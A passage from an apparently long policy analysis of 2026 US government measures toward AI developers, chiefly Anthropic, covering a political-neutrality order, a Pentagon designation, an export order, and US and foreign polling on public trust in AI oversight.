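Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested models for The Washington Post three months after that deadline. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and DeepSeek's did so almost as often. OpenAI sells to American agencies, while DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has little reason to please them. If the order had pushed sellers strongly towards neutrality, OpenAI's answers should have been more balanced than DeepSeek's. Gemini, made by Google, another seller, presented both sides in more than 90% of its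 answers. But Google had faced a conservative backlash over Gemini's historically inaccurate images well before the order, so it already had a reason to be careful.

OpenAI said it could not reproduce the Post's results. Schaul limited answers to 30 words, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* concludes that Trump's campaign hasn't changed the general lean so far. A single round of tests can't establish that, because it doesn't show how the models would have leaned without the order.

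Any estimate of the order's effect has to account for the earlier trend. *POW* (2025) compares successive models and finds that the later ones from most providers leaned further left than their predecessors. Suppose models drifted from 10 to 20 points left of centre in the two years before the order, then stayed at 20 for a year. If the drift would otherwise have continued to 25, something held it back by 5 points, even though a simple before-and-after comparison would show no change.

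For *Changing Tunes*, researchers put 200 political questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The models generally stayed neutral, but their answers drifted slightly to the right, often when a new version came out. They also hedged more over time, which is consistent with the order's requirement that models admit uncertainty. However, all three companies sell to the government, so the study includes no developer that the order doesn't affect.

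Companies also have a commercial reason to make their models neutral. Schaul describes an earlier study by Dartmouth and Stanford researchers in which 10,000 Americans rated models' answers and preferred neutral ones, even over answers that matched their own party's views.

Unchanged answers from a chatbot would not prove that its developer had broken the rules. The White House's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) covers judgements that a developer builds in intentionally, so a model that leans left because of the websites in its training data might comply without any change. A company could also adjust only the version that agencies use, which tests of public chatbots would miss.

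On the any-lawful-use term, companies' influence on the government was clearer than the government's influence on them. GSA dropped the broad licence and the ban on refusals in its March draft after contractors objected. The timing suggests that the objections worked, though officials may also have had doubts. No developer is publicly known to have changed a model because of the draft.

### What the designation did to Anthropic and its rivals

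The Department of Defense did not get Anthropic to change its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute still listed both limits in July 2026. The department did remove Claude from its systems, but it could have done that by ending the contract.

The designation's cost to Anthropic is harder to establish. In the prospectus for its public share offering, the company warned that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the designation and the president's order to agencies, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The warning describes possible losses, not measured ones. Companies routinely include such warnings, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO* notes that SpaceX's prospectus has a similar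 one.

Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. In August the company was on course for $65 billion a year, so that share would be less than $650 million. It may be small partly because agencies had already left, and it doesn't count lost business from defence contractors who stopped using Claude to protect their own contracts.

The designation did not deter investors. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, eight weeks after the appeals court upheld the designation, and the sale raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But fast growth can hide lost sales. If Larch's maker would have grown from $10 billion to $70 billion in annual sales without the designation but reached only $65 billion, it lost $5 billion in sales. Anthropic could better estimate any such loss by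 comparing sales to defence contractors with sales to similar companies that do no military work, before and after February.

Rival developers gave the department general permission for lawful uses, but the designation probably had little influence on that decision. OpenAI agreed its terms on the day Hegseth announced the designation, and he had been demanding "any lawful use" language since January. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that once banned military work had been reversing course since 2024. OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms days after the announcement, so the threat of designation didn't move every term in the government's favour. The threat may matter more in future negotiations now that an appeals court has upheld the designation.

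Briefs supporting Anthropic in court alleged that the designation would chill public speech, including by AI researchers. Many researchers kept speaking. Before her dismissal, Jasmine Wang wrote that she was one of 1,386 people who had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and guessed that they made up 8 to 10% of staff at frontier laboratories. But the petition did not criticise the Pentagon, and a list of signatures can't show who wanted to speak and stayed silent. An anonymous survey could compare staff at companies with and without defence contracts, but it would have to distinguish fear of the government from fear of their own employer.

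### How the instruments compare

The table grades the evidence that each measure caused a change in what developers do.

| Measure | Behaviour sought | Behaviour seen | Other explanations | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 White House commitments | Testing, security, disclosure | Companies met 53% of indicators on average | Existing practice; marketing | Weak; better for progress reports |
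| California and EU laws | Written risk policies, kept up to date | Five developers wrote fuller ones near the deadlines | Earlier promises at Seoul; outside criticism | Moderate for documents, weak for conduct |
| Joint Commitment | Internal controls and audits | First deadline not yet reached | Evaluations already under way | None yet |
| "Unbiased AI" order | Neutral answers | Little clear change; a slight drift right in one study | Users' preferences; owners' politics; new versions | Weak |
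| GSA's March draft | No refusals based on company policy | No known change; GSA withdrew the demand | | None |
| Supply-chain designation | Anthropic drops two limits | Anthropic kept both | | Good evidence that it failed |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No foreign access without a licence | Anthropic shut off both models within five hours | None plausible | Strong |

The export order is the clearest case of a measure changing what a developer did. Both models were running normally until the letter arrived, and Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available. No other event that evening explains why Anthropic would switch off its newest product. The changes it made before the order ended were probably also a result of the order, although the company might have improved its filters anyway after a serious bypass.

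Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's export order but refused the Department of Defense's terms, partly because defying the order could have brought criminal penalties, while refusing the terms cost it a small share of its sales. Anthropic could also obey the order without giving up a principle it had defended in public, so a future government can't assume that a larger penalty would have made the company change its two limits.

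The export order is also the easiest measure to judge, since anyone could see that Fable had stopped working. A law that made developers somewhat more careful in training might do more good over ten years but have no such visible effect. The grades therefore show how well outsiders can detect an effect, not how large or useful it is.

### Restraint that no government ordered

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It has also built restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal. Anthropic has announced that it will wait 14 days before using a new model internally,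 and OpenAI has announced that it will shift 5 to 10% of its computing resources to safety work.

A six-week delay is a real sacrifice, since by Amodei's account only a few months often separate the leading American laboratories. Anthropic delayed the training run in November without waiting for anyone else, even though by the summer it had weakened its pledge to pause on its own and endorsed a wider pause only if other well-resourced companies stopped too. Researchers who grade only written frameworks would have predicted no delay.

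Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. He may well have acted on conviction, since he had called in September for the industry to slow down. But developers, including Anthropic, had reported many incidents since July. KTVU also reports that OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 after its researchers raised safety concerns. A company that had just sold $81 billion in shares had good reason to avoid another scandal.

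The government had not ordered any of this, but Anthropic had been through one shutdown and had warned investors that another could follow. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the industry, according to NDTV Profit. Anthropic's delay resembles what federal agencies had advised in October about starting training runs. However, Trump had largely rejected calls for more regulation, so a company that wanted only to please him had little reason to slow down.

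Internal documents would best separate these motives, particularly any plan for the delay that predates the June shutdown or the September accord. The content of the work would also help. Officials had pressed Anthropic about bypasses and foreign access, so extra security around the weights fits both government pressure and the company's own aims, while extra alignment work points more towards its own aims. If developers with little to fear from Washington also slowed down after the summer's hacking incidents, the incidents would be a better explanation than American policy.

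Outsiders also need to know whether the restraint is real. A company can move 5% of its computing to "safety" by relabeling existing security work, so OpenAI would have to publish what it counted before and after. Anthropic's delay will be easier to check. If training begins in January whether or not the safeguards are ready, the company will only have changed its timetable. Postponing again because a named safeguard failed a test would show that Anthropic can stop a training run to meet its own standard, without an order from anyone.

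## What these measures do to public trust

Trust in AI companies, trust in the government to control AI, and approval of a particular measure are separate opinions. A voter who distrusts both Anthropic and the Commerce Department may still have approved of the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models because she thought a pause was safer. Another voter may trust the department but think this order was a mistake.

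### Low trust in companies and in government

Pew surveyed 5,119 American adults from February 17 to 23, 2026, just before Anthropic and the Department of Defense broke with each other. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Since these figures total 126%, at least 26% must have had little or no confidence in either.

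An earlier and much larger survey put the companies last. YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025. It found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic is a party to these disputes and has proposed independent testing, so the high figure for experts suits it, although the low figure for companies does not.

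The two surveys are compatible because they asked about different things, and someone can believe that the government should decide while expecting it to decide badly. An October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found both attitudes. About 8 in 10 adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

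Trust in government also depends on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes how Democrats overtook Republicans in doubting that the government can regulate AI. If Democrats' trust fell further after the export order, either the order or their general opinion of the president could be the cause.

Trust in companies can also mean several things. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that only 27% of adults in a 2026 survey by Gallup and Bentley University trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. That question covers any business that uses AI, including banks and shops with chatbots, so the result is weak evidence of how people rate the few companies that train frontier models.

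### Who should have the final say

On February 25, the day after Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that when the question mentioned no downside to such limits, 67% said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government disagrees. When the alternative was to give the military full access "to ensure national security", 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict use.

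Two more polls followed in March, after the designation. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026) asked people to choose between company restrictions and letting the military use the tools "any way it wants". Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) added a third option, that the two sides should work out a compromise, which 23% chose. It also described the dispute and asked people which side they were on.

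In June, while the export order was in force, the polling firm Verasight asked about safety disputes in general. Respondents favoured the government by more than three to one (*June 2026 AI Survey*, 2026).

| Poll (2026) | Sample | Question | For the company | For the government or military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, February 25 | 1,976 adults | May companies restrict use, or must they give the military full access? | 53% | 29% |
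| YouGov, March 6–9 | 1,563 adult citizens | May companies restrict military use, or may the military use AI any way it wants? | 44% | 25% |
| Change Research, March 8–12 | 1,541 registered voters | Who decides, with compromise as an option? | 42% | 17% |
| Change Research, same poll | The same voters | Anthropic or Hegseth? | 47% | 31% |
| Verasight, June 18–19 | 1,690 adults | Who should have the final say in disputes over AI safety? | 15% | 49% |

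The larger group backed the company in the winter and the government in the summer. Opinion may have changed, but a simpler explanation is that more people chose the side asking for restraint both times. In the first dispute, Anthropic wanted tighter limits than the Department of Defense did, but in the second it wanted to keep a model available that the Commerce Department thought unsafe.

Democrats fit this explanation well. They preferred company restrictions to military freedom by 64% to 10% in March, yet 53% of them gave the government the final say on safety in June, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Republicans don't fit it, because they favoured the military by 47% to 24% in March and 52% of them also gave the government the final say in June. They may simply have been supporting an administration they liked.

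The winter polls also have a weakness that helps Anthropic. The department was asking for every *lawful* use, but pollsters offered the choices "full access", "any way it wants", and use "whether the company agrees or not". Respondents who think the law is an adequate limit had no option that matched their view. Adding the word "lawful" would have tested the department's actual position, and might well have won it more support.

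Public opinion also depends on what the government wants to use the AI for. Data for Progress polled 1,251 likely voters from March 6 to 8 for Demand Progress, a group that campaigns against surveillance. In Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026), 53% said the government should not be able to compel unrestricted access to AI for military operations, and 66% said the same about analysing Americans' personal data. The 13-point gap suggests that some people would let the government override a company for military operations but not to analyse Americans' data.

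In the Morning Consult survey, 56% of respondents had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, and only 12% had heard "a lot". Among those aware of it, 50% called penalising Anthropic government overreach and 35% called it necessary. The memo's summary gives these figures as 47% and 29% without identifying the group they describe, so the 50% and 35% figures are safer to use.

When polls don't make people choose between government and companies, just over half support a role for each. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of registered voters, 54% wanted the technology industry to have a great deal of responsibility for addressing AI, and 51% wanted the same of the federal government. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 54% wanted the government to make the rules and 53% wanted companies to make them together, while only 16% wanted each company to make its own. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News,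 2026) reports that a September survey of 2,051 adults also found that Americans wanted companies and the government to manage AI together. These answers support shared control but don't show who should have the final say when the two disagree, which was the issue in the dispute between Anthropic and the government.

### Approval of a blocking power and of public shares

A large majority of Americans support a government power to stop dangerous AI models. In the June Verasight survey, 81% said the federal government should be able to block an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk", and 89% supported independent review before deployment. Verasight attributed this partly to Americans' trust in the government to judge whether models are safe. But when it asked whom people trusted more to decide whether Anthropic's model was safe, only 30% chose the government, while 14% chose Anthropic and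 56% said they didn't know enough. Most respondents therefore supported the power without expressing trust in the officials who were using a similar one that week.

The wording probably raises the 81% figure. Every powerful model poses some risk, and the question leaves out how large the risk must be, who has to find it and whether the developer can appeal. Verasight also reported no "not sure" answers to this question, whereas 35% of respondents gave that answer when asked who should have the final say. People with no firm opinion will find it easier to support blocking something risky than to oppose blocking it.

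Poll results also depend on the alternatives offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for regulation, reports that likely voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 14%. The institute polled 1,007 people on June 10 and 11, just before the export order. Few people in the debate over frontier AI want no rules at all, so that result is weak evidence of whether voters prefer a statute to voluntary agreements, though the institute reports that respondents also preferred mandatory standards to the other alternatives it offered.

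British opinion is similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that nearly nine in ten people in the UK thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

Verasight told a random half of its survey sample that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund, and told the other half that the senator was Bernie Sanders. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it. Each half had about 845 people, and after allowing for the survey's weighting, chance alone could produce a gap of about 5 points. The drop among Republicans, from 59% to 48%, is more convincing evidence that his name reduces support, though it is based on fewer people. Neither version mentioned what the transfer might do to share prices or pensions, so support may fall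 if opponents campaign against the bill.

### How to test who should oversee a model

The Sanders experiment varied the sponsor of a measure but not the overseer. To find out whether oversight itself makes people trust a model, researchers would have to vary the overseer. For example, they could tell respondents that a hospital plans to use Larch, a fictional model, to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. They could then randomly split respondents into four equal groups and tell each group that a different party had checked Larch for safety: its maker, a government agency, an independent laboratory, or the maker and the agency together. All respondents would then say whether they would trust the hospital's system.

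Reliably detecting a 5-point difference between any two versions would take nearly 1,600 people per version, or about 6,300 in all. The researchers could also name the president in half of the descriptions that involve the agency. If trust changed only when people read his name, the researchers would know that respondents were judging the administration more than the idea of government oversight.

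Asking people to predict their own reactions is a weaker method. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports that most AI users support slowing development and say it would help build trust in the models. They may be right, but people often misjudge how they will feel, and these users may feel differently about a slowdown once it delays a product they want.

### What users did after the break

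Some people reacted to the Pentagon dispute by uninstalling ChatGPT or giving it one-star reviews. OpenAI announced its agreement with the department late on Friday, February 27, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on Saturday as on Friday. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) also reports that one-star reviews of the app rose by 775% that Saturday.

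Meanwhile, Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, when it reached the top of Apple's US App Store. Revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 28% and 25% on those days, which is better evidence of commitment than free downloads. On March 2, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time.

Most of ChatGPT's users stayed. Its US daily users fell by 13% on Saturday, but many people use work tools less at weekends, and the number was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Visits to its US website fell further, by 17% from the previous week. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so if 0.5% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 30%.

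Part of Claude's rise has other explanations. Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign that mocked advertisements in ChatGPT, and Claude entered the App Store's top ten on February 13, according to 9to5Mac. Anthropic had also released a feature that lets new users import information another chatbot has stored about them. Publicity alone may have led people to try an app they had never heard of, whatever they thought of the Pentagon.

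But the advertising can't easily explain the timing. Claude had slipped more than 20 places below the top by February 22, then jumped to first place six days later. Google's Gemini offers a rough comparison, since it had no part in the public dispute that weekend. Its downloads rose by 9%, compared with the usual 2%, so general interest in AI apps may explain a little of Claude's gain but not most of it. The dispute is the most likely cause of the jump.

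It is much harder to tell how long the change lasted. Lee's figures end on March 3, when ChatGPT uninstalls were still rising and Claude had led the App Store for four days. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear. By June, 9% of the adults Verasight asked about recent use had used Claude in the past 30 days, and 45% had used ChatGPT. Without the same survey from January, the 9% could reflect a lasting gain or the level Claude would have reached anyway.

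Switching apps also measures something narrower than trust. A user may have left ChatGPT to punish OpenAI for dealing with this administration but still believed its model was safe. Another may have lost all trust in OpenAI but kept the app because her employer pays for it.

### A before-and-after study

None of these polls compared the same people's answers to a question about trust before and after a government measure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania came close, interviewing 1,241 adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% over the same period, so the panel could detect a large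 shift in opinion.

Annenberg did its summer interviews from June 16 to 28 and from July 7 to 19, and the Commerce Department withdrew the export order on June 30. But Annenberg didn't ask whether people trusted AI companies or the government, so researchers can't compare trust during the order with trust just after it.

A better study would ask the same people every month how much they trust each leading developer, how much they trust the government to control AI, and whether they approve of any recent measure they have heard of. When officials next restrict a model, the researchers would compare each person's answers before and after. They could check for general changes in mood by looking at trust in developers the measure doesn't cover, and for changes in the president's popularity by looking at trust in the government on an unrelated subject, such as food safety.

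The panel would need to be larger than Annenberg's. Judging by the precision Annenberg achieved, a panel of about 1,240 people can reliably detect a shift of roughly 5 points. But if 44% of people notice a measure and their trust falls by 10 points, average trust falls by only 4.4 points. A study of that size could therefore miss a substantial reaction among the people who noticed.

### Customers and governments abroad

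People outside the United States had some doubts about American control of AI before the export order. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. The report also found that a global average of 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI, with 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia. These figures predate the order, so they are a baseline for measuring its effect.

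The June order gave foreign customers a more specific reason for doubt because it covered every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes the furious debate that followed over whether American oversight was really voluntary. American organisations were also the first to get Mythos 5 back. Hospitals in Toronto and Chicago lost Fable 5 on the same evening, but only the Toronto hospital learned that the US government was willing to exclude it because of where its staff came from.

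Chinese scholars responded within three days. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) presented the order as part of a new turn in policy. It described the order as requiring Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access, whereas the letter formally required a licence. The difference was small for a foreign user with no licence and no warning. Because Anthropic already refused to serve China, this analysis is a poor guide to how paying customers in allied countries felt.

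Those customers could lose trust without leaving. Suppose a Dutch bank runs its fraud checks on Larch and loses €200,000 each day the model is unavailable. An 18-day shutdown like the one in June would cost it €3.6 million. If keeping an open-weight model ready as a backup costs €1 million a year, the bank should buy the backup once it thinks the yearly chance of such a shutdown is above 28%. It would still pay for Larch every day, so its loss of confidence would not show up in the developer's sales figures.

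An allied government whose police or tax office depends on Larch has to consider both the cost of an outage and the risk that officials in Washington could interrupt that office's work during an unrelated dispute. The government could ask for a treaty exempting allies from orders to interrupt service, help pay for a European model, or require its agencies to be able to switch models. A change in its purchasing rules would be better evidence of lost trust than a minister's complaint, because the change would cost the government money.

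Researchers could measure the order's effect on foreign customers by comparing them with American ones. Both groups lost the models for almost three weeks, so both had reason to try another supplier in June. If foreign customers moved more of their work to other suppliers or open-weight models than American customers did, and kept it there after July, the difference would show how much business American developers lost because of the exclusion by nationality. Anthropic and the cloud companies that resell its models have the records for this comparison.
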